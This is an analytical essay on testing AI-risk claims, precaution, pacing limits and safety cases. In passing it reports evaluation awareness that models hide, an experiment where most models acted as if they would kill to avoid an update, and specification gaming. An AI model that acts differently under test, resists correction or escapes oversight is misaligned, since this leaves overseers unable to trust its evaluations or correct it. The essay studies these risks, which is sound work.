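Evaluators can't rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognized a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. In 43 percent of Anthropic's audit records for Mythos 5.2, tools that look inside the model suggested that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of whether this made the model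 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

### Is reassurance any easier to test?

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known demand for falsifiability in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called it unscientific to believe that AI might kill everyone, and asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how we would know we were entering a danger zone. His last question is the most useful because answering it requires naming signs that would appear before a disaster.

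The same questions apply to his own reassurance. He argued that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Anthropic's scenario, in which nine out of ten models acted as if they would kill to avoid an update, looks like some evidence against this. A defender could say that the models were only imitating characters in stories, and might be right. But if the defender treats every apparent goal as imitation, no behaviour could count against the claim that AI has no goals.

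People who worry about AI sometimes argue that falsifiability is symmetric. They say that calling a theory unfalsifiable only means it leads to the same predictions as its rival, so "AI will kill us" and "it will be fine" are equally untestable until it is too late. Opponents reply that if Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the claim that he never will, whereas a day without his return would not refute the claim that he will return one day. Supporters answer that anyone who expects a return must think there is some chance of it happening tomorrow, so each day without one counts slightly against the claim.

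The two sides mean different things by "unfalsifiable". In Popper's sense, falsifiability isn't symmetric. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans refutes "there is a black swan somewhere". In terms of probability, evidence that lowers belief in a claim must raise belief in its denial by the same amount. Suppose someone sees a 30 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within 50 years, spread evenly over the period. After ten years without one, her estimate for the remaining 40 should fall to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.70), or about 26 percent. If she thinks the danger begins only when AI passes a certain level of ability, quiet years before then should barely change her estimate, and both she and her critics need another kind of evidence.

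The strict version doesn't help critics of doom much either. "No AI will ever kill everyone" is falsifiable in Popper's sense, but only by an event that would leave nobody to observe it. When neither side can test its claim, the critics tend to rely on a low starting probability based on the good record of past technologies. That may be reasonable, but it is an argument about which reference class AI belongs in, not about falsifiability.

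Yudkowsky answers the demand for predictions by arguing that end points can be easier to predict than the steps on the way. For example, people can predict that a strong chess program will beat a human without being able to predict its moves. His critics reply that a scientist who forecasts the climate of 2100 can usually forecast 2040 and 2070 as well, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to look for it next month. The chess prediction also depends on thousands of earlier games that the program won. A theory can justify near certainty about an ending without predicting every step, but it should rule out some intermediate events.

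A warning also has to rule out something that people with rival views expect. People who warned about AI decades ago were right that it would become powerful sooner than most experts thought. That is evidence against those who said such AI was impossible, but not against optimists who expected the same progress and a good outcome. Some people credit MIRI with foreseeing that AI would exploit flaws in its instructions, but a reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that researchers knew this before MIRI existed. In a 1998 study, researchers rewarded a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal but didn't punish it for moving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

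### Judging the premises

A claim about the future usually rests on claims about the present. One reader told Barnett and colleagues that if a risk follows logically from how a future system would work, it makes no sense to object that nobody has observed it yet. That is right if people can examine the premises. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in The Argument, identifies three explicit premises in the book and two more that the book relies on but barely defends. A review in Lawfare concludes that the book's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

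Part of the dispute with Mechanize is already about premises. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped people to pass on their genes but produced people who invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds little information compared with the brain, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, who will very probably think it immoral to lend money at interest if everyone in the child's culture does.

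One reader objected that developers have less fine control than it seems, because training also works through a simple score and a simple rule for adjusting connections, which would easily fit into DNA. S.K. objected to the comparison with children, because societies that condemn extramarital sex have never managed to abolish it. Researchers can make progress on this without waiting for a superintelligence, by training systems towards a stated goal and measuring how often they end up pursuing something else.

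Reassuring arguments deserve the same treatment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) rewrites three of them as numbered premises. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, partly because it increases hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that it does, and think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that the rush to develop AI then made more people worry about extinction.

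### Three ways to be untestable

People use "unfalsifiable" for three different problems, each of which calls for a different response.

| Why nobody can test the claim now | Alarming example | Reassuring example | What people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the tools yet | Models have goals that today's methods can't detect | Better tools will show that models have no hidden goals | Build the tools, and write down beforehand what each side expects them to find |
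| Only a disaster would settle it | The first superintelligent AI will kill everyone | No AI will ever kill everyone | Test the premises on weaker systems |
| It fits whatever happens | Good behaviour shows that AI is biding its time, and bad behaviour shows its true nature | Good behaviour shows that AI is safe, and bad behaviour shows that developers find problems and fix them | Ask for a version that rules something out, and give the claim no weight until then |

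A claim isn't weaker because we lack the tools to test it. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. A claim that only a disaster would settle can also be well supported. We know a nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people because we know what single bombs do. A claim is empty only if it fits every possible outcome, and this test applies to reassurances as well as warnings.

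On Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, only a disaster would settle their main claim. They argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that those methods then have to work the first time on AI that could. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the change from one to the other will be so sharp. They expect a long period in which AI systems, like large companies, can resist control in some ways but can't take over the world, so people can see what goes wrong and correct it. Evidence about how sharp the change is will arrive before any catastrophe, because a middle period would produce serious, visible and survivable failures.

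Both sides come close to making unfalsifiable claims when they interpret the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a problem that seems fixed may only be hidden. Barnett and colleagues take the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as proof that developers can keep making AI safer, and they expect developers to fix today's failures, but they don't say which failure would change their minds.

### How to repair a claim

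"Advanced AI will turn on us in some way that nobody can foresee" has no date, no measure and no result that would count against it. To repair it, the person making it has to say what she expects to happen before any disaster, by when, and what would make her less confident. She might say:

1. I give an AI catastrophe this century a 20 percent chance.
2. At the end of 2028, an outside group will test the newest models from the three largest developers. It will use disguised scenarios in which a model can escape oversight although its instructions clearly forbid this.
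3. I think it is equally likely that the models will do so in more or in less than 2 percent of cases.
4. If the rate is higher, I will move to 30 percent. If it is lower, and the models behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test, I will move to 10 percent.

The last condition allows a third result, in which the rate is low but the models behave differently when they suspect a test. She should say in advance what she would believe in that case. If she would stay at 20 percent, she has to adjust her other figures so that the average is still 20. Otherwise, she can use test awareness as an excuse whenever she doesn't like the result.

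An optimist can do the same. Suppose he gives a catastrophe a 2 percent chance because he trusts developers to fix problems as they appear. He could name five kinds of misbehaviour in current models and predict that at least four will be rarer in 2028 models under the same tests. If he is 90 percent confident in this prediction and would raise his estimate of catastrophe to 4 percent if it fails, he should lower the estimate to about 1.8 percent if it comes true.

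*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* suggests that people who can't put a number on their fears describe the limits of their own reasoning. For example, they can say that they see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive, instead of saying that everyone will die. Others can then ask about those few ways without first arguing over whether anyone can predict the future. A commenter proposed also naming the conditions under which the reasoning would fail and describing what the world would look like if it were wrong. Another asked whether this leaves out unknown unknowns. It does, but someone who has said what she expects will still notice when events stop matching it, even if she never imagined the cause.

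A bet is a less satisfactory test. Two readers of Barnett and colleagues' essay tried to agree on a bet about AI risk, but the pessimist pointed out that winnings would be worthless to him after a catastrophe. They discussed a loan instead. The optimist would give him $1,000 immediately, and he would repay at least twice as much, adjusted for investment returns, if the world was still in good order around 2035. Such a bet shows that both people are sincere, but it gives everyone else no new evidence until the repayment is due, so a prediction about the models of 2028 would be more useful.

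## When do unforeseen dangers justify precaution?

Drivers carry a spare tyre even when they don't expect a puncture, because a spare is inexpensive and being stranded overnight could be serious. Similarly, people can have good reason to guard against unforeseen dangers from AI without believing that a disaster is likely. But precautions also use resources, and they can have unforeseen effects of their own.

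### Why ignorance might cancel itself out

One objection to precaution is that people should treat the unforeseen effects of AI as cancelling out and decide on the basis of what they know. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, nobody can foresee whether the surprises will be good or bad. A new system might cause a disaster that nobody had imagined, or prevent one, and so might delaying it. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) attributes versions of this view to the philosopher William MacAskill and to Nate Soares. Soares can hold it and still warn of disaster, because his warning depends on specific claims about how developers train AI.

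This reasoning is often right. It justifies treating a dropped pencil as safe, and a town choosing between two bus timetables can ignore the unforeseen effects of both.

DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the unforeseen effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they cancel out. If chemists discover that a new pesticide harms bees, they have some reason to suspect other harms they haven't found, so they can no longer assume that the unknown effects cancel out. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether the unforeseen effects of AI are good or bad overall. To justify precaution, someone has to give a reason to weigh bad surprises more heavily than good ones.

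### Four reasons to be cautious

Unforeseen dangers justify precaution mainly when most surprises in the field are bad, the harm cannot be undone, losses grow faster than the size of the error, or waiting would provide information.

If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that covers only known risks will make poorly understood options look better than they are. Grant and Quiggin see precaution as a way to correct that bias. Engineered systems give some support for the premise that most surprises are unpleasant. A car works because thousands of parts fit together, so an unplanned change to one is much more likely to make the car worse than better. The same is probably true of an AI system that a hospital relies on. It is less clear that the premise holds for AI's effects on society as a whole. Printing, for example, brought both religious wars and modern science. The records of past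 surprises can't show whether most were unpleasant, because researchers mostly counted the bad ones. The drug studies, for example, counted new dangers but not new uses.

Irreversible harm matters most when waiting would teach people something. Suppose a company could publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and alter it. The company sees a 90 percent chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 10 percent chance of a harm of 50. Publishing today is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If the company waited a year, it would lose 1 but learn whether the model was harmful, and it would publish only if the model was safe. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average.

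The answer changes if the company keeps the model on its own servers and can switch it off after losing only 2. Releasing it today is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8, so the company shouldn't wait. It also shouldn't wait if it would learn nothing during the year, because it would lose 1 and then face the same gamble.

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Grant and Quiggin describe a defence of precaution by Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich that is based on option value. Grant and Quiggin point out that a complete risk analysis would already include this value, so the defence amounts to saying that real analyses usually leave it out.

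Some harms from AI clearly meet the condition. Nobody could reverse human extinction, or recall published weights once people have copied them. Most releases are easier to reverse, as OpenAI showed in July 2026 when it paused access to a model that had failed in new ways. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example when a patient dies waiting for a treatment.

How much we would learn about AI by waiting depends on what people do in the meantime. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its own risk assessors have. Collecting such measurements for a year could change decisions. But some lessons come only from use. Rocket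 engineers, for example, made their rockets more reliable by launching them and fixing what broke.

Even if unforeseen effects are equally likely to reduce or increase an error by the same amount, they raise the expected harm when harm grows faster than the size of the error. A flood wall may hold back a river one metre above its normal level, but at two metres the river floods the town. Suppose harm equals the square of the error, so an error of 2 causes a harm of 4. If unforeseen effects are equally likely to reduce the error to 1 or increase it to 3, the harm will be 1 or 9, which averages 5 rather than 4.

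AI could plausibly work like this because the same model runs in many places. If one hospital's system fails, neighbouring hospitals can take its patients, but not if they all use the same model and it fails everywhere at once. But nobody has measured how steeply the losses would rise, and the same reasoning can also favour surprises. Research is often less like the river than like investing in twenty start-ups. The investor can lose only her stake in each, but one of them might repay it a hundredfold, so she should welcome surprises.

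### What delay costs

About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would still prevent more deaths than it allowed, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000.

That test is harder to pass than it looks, because delay has to lower the risk on balance, and it might instead give a less careful developer time to take the lead. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe another danger, which they call overhang. If companies stop building stronger models but keep discovering better ways to train them, the unused discoveries pile up. Someone could steal them, or a company could use them all at once when the limit ends. They argue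 that overhang makes delay harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained now.

Nobody can estimate the net effect of a pause to within 1 in 13,000. People who want a pause need to argue that it would reduce the risk by much more than that, so that it's clear a pause would lower the risk rather than raise it.

### Sunstein's objection

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for taking protective measures before scientists have established a danger. Under a well-known version, the Wingspread Statement of 1998 (as quoted by Grant and Quiggin), people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even when causes and effects are not fully established, and whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

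The weak version of the precautionary principle only requires people to consider unproven dangers, as any sensible analysis would, while the strong version requires them to reject anything that might cause serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in 2003 that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including regulation and doing nothing. It would forbid building advanced AI, which might escape control, and also forbid not building it, since the AI might have stopped a pandemic. Sunstein argued that the principle seems to give clear advice only when people ignore some of the risks.

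Grant and Quiggin would apply the precautionary principle only where there is a "secure" option, one that people understand well enough to expect no surprises. A secure option can still have known risks. If a hospital is considering a new AI system, its present procedures probably qualify. A secure option is hard to find for humanity as a whole, because the world would keep changing even without advanced AI, and a country that stops developing it can't make the others stop. Their version therefore suits decisions about releasing a particular model much better than decisions about whether AI should exist.

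### The strong form and the modified form

Grant and Quiggin set out two rules for cases where a secure option exists. The strong form rules out any course of action open to bad surprises. The modified form allows such a course if people can add a fallback that keeps their largest possible loss below what they expect to gain if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose a hospital could let an AI system set drug doses. It could install the system everywhere at once, or try it on one ward first and keep the old procedure ready. The figures below are in millions of pounds, relative to changing nothing.

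| | No bad surprise | Bad surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old procedure | 0 | 0 |
| Install the system everywhere | +10 | −100 |
| Try it on one ward first | +9 | −3 |

An analyst who hasn't thought of the surprise sees only the first column of figures and recommends installing the system everywhere. The strong form rules out both full installation and the trial, because either could leave the hospital worse off. The modified form allows the trial, because the hospital would lose at most 3 and expects to gain 9.

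An outsider who knew that the chance of a bad surprise was 20 percent would value the full installation at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and the trial at 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 3 = 6.6. The strong form would beat the modified one only if that chance was above 75 percent. Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified form does better on average whenever the chance of a bad surprise is below 50 percent and the fallback meets their condition.

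However, the fallback has to work. If the trial missed the hazard half the time, then in those cases the hospital would install the system everywhere and lose 101, including the loss from the trial itself. The expected value of the trial would be 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 101) = −3.2, and the hospital would do better to follow the strong form. The trial would have to catch about two-thirds of such hazards to be worth running. This is a serious difficulty for AI, because some models behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

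The hospital can't derive either rule from its own figures. As far as it can see, the trial costs 1 and achieves nothing. Its only reason to run one is the inductive argument for expecting surprises: new systems have surprised it before. *A preference model for choice subject to surprise* (Grant and Quiggin, 2015) later gave axioms that justify both forms for someone who first excludes some options in this way and then applies ordinary decision theory to the rest.

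Their model also gives a reason to put the burden of proof on developers. If a regulator will approve a project without a study, a developer who keeps the profits while the public bears the harm has no reason to pay for one, because the study could only lead to a rejection. If the regulator rejects every project submitted without a study, a developer who expects to earn more than the study costs will usually pay for it.

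### "You never know"

People have also used unknown unknowns to argue for things they already wanted. Crease (2016) discusses two examples in *Unknown unknowns*. One is the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq, which he compares to shooting a suspect who shows no sign of ill intent, on the grounds that "You never know!" The other is an article by Peter Reynosa, a poet and painter, who claimed that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the world but was vague about how.

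In the children's story, an acorn hits Chicken Little on the head, and she tells the other animals that the sky is falling. Crease thinks these arguments are worse than hers, because they are based on an event that only could have happened.

The conditions for precaution support his position on Iraq. Invasion was the option most open to bad surprises, and nobody could undo it. Waiting would have provided more information, since United Nations inspectors were searching the country until days before the war began. Anyone who took unknown unknowns seriously had a reason to let the inspectors finish.

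Crease's explanation of what is wrong with such arguments rules out too much. He divides probabilities into established ones, which rest on sound principles and observed frequencies, and "fictive" ones, which rest on untested assumptions and which it would be folly to act on. Someone could concoct a theory that gives poetry a small chance of causing mass murder, he says, and that would be no reason to ban poets. He is right about poets, but his rule would also forbid acting on the risk of a nuclear war between major powers, which has never happened. The theory about poets fails because nothing supports any of its steps, whereas people know a great deal about missiles, false warnings and the effects of bombs.

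### Pascal's mugging

A stranger asks for the £100 in your wallet and promises to use magic to bring you £1,000 trillion tomorrow. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth. On average you would get back £1,000, so it seems you should pay. If you say the chance is smaller, he can promise more. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this puzzle Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

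Arguments about unforeseen catastrophes can take the same form. If a disaster would be bad enough, even the smallest chance of it seems to justify any precaution.

One defence is to act only on dangers with a mechanism and a rate. The stranger can't explain how his magic works, so you have no reason to think he is more likely to reward you for paying than to punish you. He also has no record of past payments, and only a record of payments as large as the one he promises would count. Suppose strangers keep one in ten of their promises to pay £10, and each tenfold increase in the sum makes payment at least ten times rarer. The average return is then never more than £1, however much he promises, because the rate depends on past payments and he can't raise it by talking.

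Asteroids pass this test. Astronomers know how they hit the Earth, and craters show roughly how much rarer the large ones are, so it makes sense to spend some money looking for them.

The test doesn't prove that the stranger is lying, and it might reject a real danger that is too new to have a rate. In that case, people can sometimes use rates for parts of the mechanism, such as how often AI systems in tests get around restrictions. Most warnings about AI are not muggings, because they don't rely on tiny probabilities. But someone who says that AI might do something so terrible that a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is reason enough to stop is making the stranger's argument. So is someone who says that we must race ahead because of a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating countless happy lives.

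### Are we clueless about which act is better?

Some philosophers think unawareness causes deeper trouble, because it undermines the case for precaution and the case against it alike. DiGiovanni's argument concerns people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at any time:

1. To prefer one act to another on these grounds, we need reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would prefer it too.
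2. If our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason either way.
3. Because so many possible consequences haven't occurred to us, our picture is that coarse.
4. Therefore nobody can justify preferring any act to any other on these grounds.

He doesn't conclude that nothing matters. Honesty and compassion, for example, can still guide people who have no idea how their actions will affect the distant future.

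In August 2026 an online forum held a competition for the best criticism of the argument. It attracted 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). The judges, who included DiGiovanni, gave first prize to Elliott Thornley but said that none of the essays had significantly changed their minds.

Thornley argued that even someone who can't settle on a single set of probabilities can rule out some options. Suppose two sets of probabilities seem equally reasonable. Option A is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, option B is worth 0 and 10, and option C is worth 4 under both. Tossing a coin between A and B is worth 5 under either set, so it beats C. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, admired the argument but replied that the remaining options have only weak support. Staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be the best choice under one set of probabilities and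 terrible under another set that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

Magnus Vinding objected to the all-or-nothing rule behind the conclusion. Even if one act is better than another under 99 of 100 reasonable sets of probabilities, the rule favors neither, just as it would if the sets were split evenly. He proposed degrees of preference instead. Clifton doubted that this would help in practice, because nobody can say exactly which sets count as reasonable.

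*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. Chess programs also have limited time, and Stockfish, one of the best, searches for longer when its choice of move has recently changed. West uses a result from probability theory to calculate the maximum chance that more thought would reverse a decision. If you think A is better than B by 30, and expect further thought to shift that figure by about 10 in either direction, the chance of a reversal is at most 1 ÷ (1 + (30 ÷ 10)²), or 10 percent.

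The calculation works only if people can estimate how much their minds will change, and West argues that they can because they tend to think of the most important considerations first. A commenter objected that chess programs rely on experience of a vast number of similar games, and nobody has comparable experience of the distant future. West's limit covers only conclusions that people could reach from facts they already have, so it would not have helped a conservationist who didn't know what else her moth could eat.

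Jim Buhler, in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, asks at what point we no longer understand a decision well enough. DiGiovanni answers that we reach it when our choice depends on arbitrary decisions about how to fill in the details. He allows people to trust their judgement on smaller-scale decisions if they understand the mechanisms at work and have a record of success in similar cases. A government deciding whether companies should monitor their AI agents more closely over the next five years at least comes close to meeting these conditions. His argument applies much more strongly to anyone who defends a precaution by its effects on trillions of people in the distant future.

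### Limits on how capable AI can become

In the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

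The post suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Roughly speaking, a model that gives the correct next word a one in four chance has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress.

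This proposal resembles Grant and Quiggin's modified form, under which development may continue if the developer shows that its safeguards are good enough. The proposal also suits unforeseen dangers, because a limit on general ability restrains dangers that nobody has listed, whereas a test for help with biological weapons can only catch that one danger. The delay would have a purpose too, since Pachocki would keep each limit in place until researchers reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

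But the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the idea a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh on the idea but fair to the proposal as it stands, because a safeguard can't count as a fallback until someone says how much damage it would prevent.

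Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic four days later, publishing the company's figures too and agreeing that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But perplexity describes a model after it has learned to predict text and before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity could therefore push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

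Companies could also evade the perplexity limit. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never wrote the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to a letter that does occur. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because it would gain some time and others could improve it. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted the discovery of better training methods.

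One argument for shared rules is that a company acting alone can put itself at a disadvantage. OpenAI says its pause in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost". A company that expects its rivals to carry on may also doubt that its own pause makes anyone safer.

### How much evidence should policy wait for?

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that governments should base AI policy on evidence and use policy to produce more of it. They recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that governments monitor harms after release, and that the law protect independent researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

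In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worried that people could use demands for evidence to delay AI regulation, as tobacco companies had done for decades by insisting that the science was unsettled. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems, so a government that waits for proof may be relying on companies that have little reason to supply it. The paper listed 15 goals for regulation that would help people identify and study risks.

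Both papers recommend that governments make companies reveal more, and they differ mainly in emphasis. Bommasani and colleagues worry more about acting on poor evidence, while Casper and colleagues worry more about a lack of evidence being used as an excuse for inaction. For unforeseen dangers, Casper and colleagues have the stronger point, since nobody can collect evidence about a hazard nobody has thought of. But this only supports measures that help people notice hazards, such as incident reports and outside inspections. These are cheap, work for dangers that nobody has named, and are easy to repeal if they turn up nothing.

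A long ban on training stronger models needs more support than a reporting rule, because it could cost far more and might be hard to reverse. A government can drop a reporting rule next year, but it can't quickly rebuild a research programme whose staff have moved abroad.

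## How can a safety case allow for hazards that nobody has identified?

If developers may continue only while their safeguards are good enough, they need a way to show that the safeguards meet that standard. Companies in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries often do this with a safety case, and AI companies have begun to write them too. Engineers have found some ways to allow for unforeseen hazards in a safety case, even though the people writing it can argue only about hazards they have thought of.

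### The step nobody wrote down

Suppose a small firm wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The main claim of its safety case is that the agent will not lose the firm more than £10,000 in a year. The firm supports this with three narrower claims, each with its own evidence:

- The agent doesn't pay fake invoices. In a test, it rejected all 500 fakes.
- The agent doesn't pay the wrong amount. Separate software compares every payment with the original order.
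- The agent doesn't pay twice. The bank blocks any invoice number it has seen before.

The argument is the reasoning that connects these claims to the main one. In this case, the argument is that an agent can't lose much money if it makes none of these mistakes.

Then a thief, posing as a real supplier, sends the agent new bank details. The agent pays a genuine invoice for £15,000, once and in the right amount, into the thief's account. The three narrower claims are still true and well supported, but the main claim is false. The argument relied on an unstated assumption that there were only three ways to lose money.

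*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing such assumptions into the safety case as "completeness claims", so that reviewers can see and challenge them. Stating them doesn't make them true, but the firm can also make its argument depend on them less. It could keep only £5,000 in the account the agent uses, and have the owner check the week's payments before topping it up. If the owner switches the agent off at the first sign of trouble, the firm will lose at most £5,000, whatever the cause. The firm still has to assume that the agent can't reach its other accounts and that the owner will notice a loss. But it can check those two assumptions, whereas it could never finish listing the ways a payment might go wrong.

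### What the US nuclear regulator does about unknown failures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a similar approach to reactors. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) set out its policy in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment). They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in an assessment, such as how often a pump fails to start. Analysts give each number a range of plausible values and carry the ranges through the calculation. Model uncertainty is doubt about how to represent part of the plant. For example, experts may disagree about how the seals on a coolant pump behave once they lose cooling. Analysts repeat the calculation under different assumptions to see whether the decision would change.

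Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the assessment includes every scenario that matters. A plant's operator may have deliberately left out some scenarios, such as earthquakes or accidents during reactor shutdown. The operator can add the missing analysis, or show that even the worst credible outcome would hardly affect the result. Neither is possible for a type of failure that nobody has recognised, and Drouin and colleagues accept that such failures "cannot be addressed analytically".

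The regulator relies on more general protections against unidentified hazards. Safety margins make equipment stronger than the expected conditions require. Layered defences, which engineers call defence in depth, put several barriers between a fault and the public. Operators also monitor the plant and take corrective action when it doesn't behave as expected. All of these can protect against a hazard that nobody has identified, as the £5,000 limit and the weekly check did for the firm.

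The layers can still fail together. At Fukushima in 2011, the same tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment that distributed their power. Engineers can check whether layers would fail independently only for causes they have thought of, so an unforeseen hazard may be more likely than a familiar one to defeat several layers at once.

The policy also leaves open how much protection is enough for unknown failures. The regulator's staff ask for less justification when the calculated risk is below about a tenth of the limit, and for more as it approaches the limit. But Drouin and colleagues don't derive that factor of ten from any estimate of the risk that assessments miss.

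### NASA's margin for surprises

Benjamin and colleagues try to derive such a figure. They point out that engineering projects routinely hold reserves of money, time and weight, but safety policies for spacecraft and reactors have not required a similar reserve for risk, so a project could pass if its calculated risk was just below the limit. They propose adding an allowance for unknown and underappreciated risks, set as a multiple of the known risk. They derive the multiples mainly from the accident records of rockets, the Space Shuttle and reactors.

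The table simplifies their conditions. Its last column shows how high the known risk could be if total risk were limited to 1 in 100.

| Conditions | Allowance, as a multiple of known risk | Highest acceptable known risk |
|---|---|---|
| People have used the same or an equivalent system at least 125 times, and its risk has levelled off | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| The system is new but its technology is familiar, with little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and open management | About 1 | 1 in 200 |
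| The technology is new and time is short, but safety comes ahead of cost and management is open | About 2 | 1 in 300 |
| The technology is new, time is short, cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety, and management is hierarchical | About 4 | 1 in 500 |
| The technology goes well beyond its makers' knowledge, under extreme time pressure, with safety well behind cost or schedule and a very rigid hierarchy | Up to 9 | 1 in 1,000 |

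If the allowance is four times the known risk, the total is five times the known risk. To keep the total within 1 in 100, the known risk can be at most 1 in 500. A project with a known risk of 1 in 300 would pass easily without the allowance, but would fail with it because the estimated total would be 1 in 60.

Benjamin and colleagues use a multiple instead of a fixed amount because safety measures often protect against more than the danger that prompted them. After foam destroyed *Columbia*, NASA began photographing shuttles in orbit to look for damage. The photographs could also reveal damage from meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues add that this reasoning fails when a measure deals only with one specific event.

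That exception matters for AI. If a developer trains a model to refuse the 200 harmful requests in its tests, the measured risk may fall almost to zero while the risk from other requests barely changes, and multiplying the measured risk by five wouldn't correct the underestimate. The multiples also apply only if the known risk comes from a thorough assessment, and it is doubtful that any AI developer has one. Judging by the descriptions in the table, a company racing its rivals to build a new kind of model belongs in one of the bottom two rows, but the figures in those rows are better evidence about rockets than about AI models.

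Even so, the table guards against both unlimited fear and false confidence. The allowance has a ceiling, and it disappears once a system has a long enough record. Anyone arguing for a larger allowance has to justify it by citing features of the technology or the organisation, and can argue for no allowance only by producing that record.

### Working back from the total

*A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) first estimates how often a system is likely to fail from any cause, then calculates how much of that risk the known causes don't explain.

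If known and unknown causes strike independently, the total chance of failure is:

total = known + unknown − known × unknown

The last term is there because the first two both count the occasions when both kinds of cause strike. Rearranging gives:

unknown = (total − known) ÷ (1 − known)

Suppose a mission has a 30 percent chance of failing overall and a 10 percent chance of failing from known causes. Out of 1,000 missions, 300 would fail, 100 of them from known causes. Unknown causes would ruin 200 of the other 900, so the chance of failure from unknown causes is about 22 percent. When Everett and Dezfuli replaced the fixed figures with ranges of plausible values, the average chance of failure from unknown causes was 23 percent.

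The total comes from experience with similar systems. According to Everett and Dezfuli, rocket failure rates have historically levelled off at around 1 in 200 launches, so it is reasonable to doubt that a new rocket will fail less than once in 500. If its designers add up the risks from the causes they know of and get 1 in 5,000, they have probably missed something.

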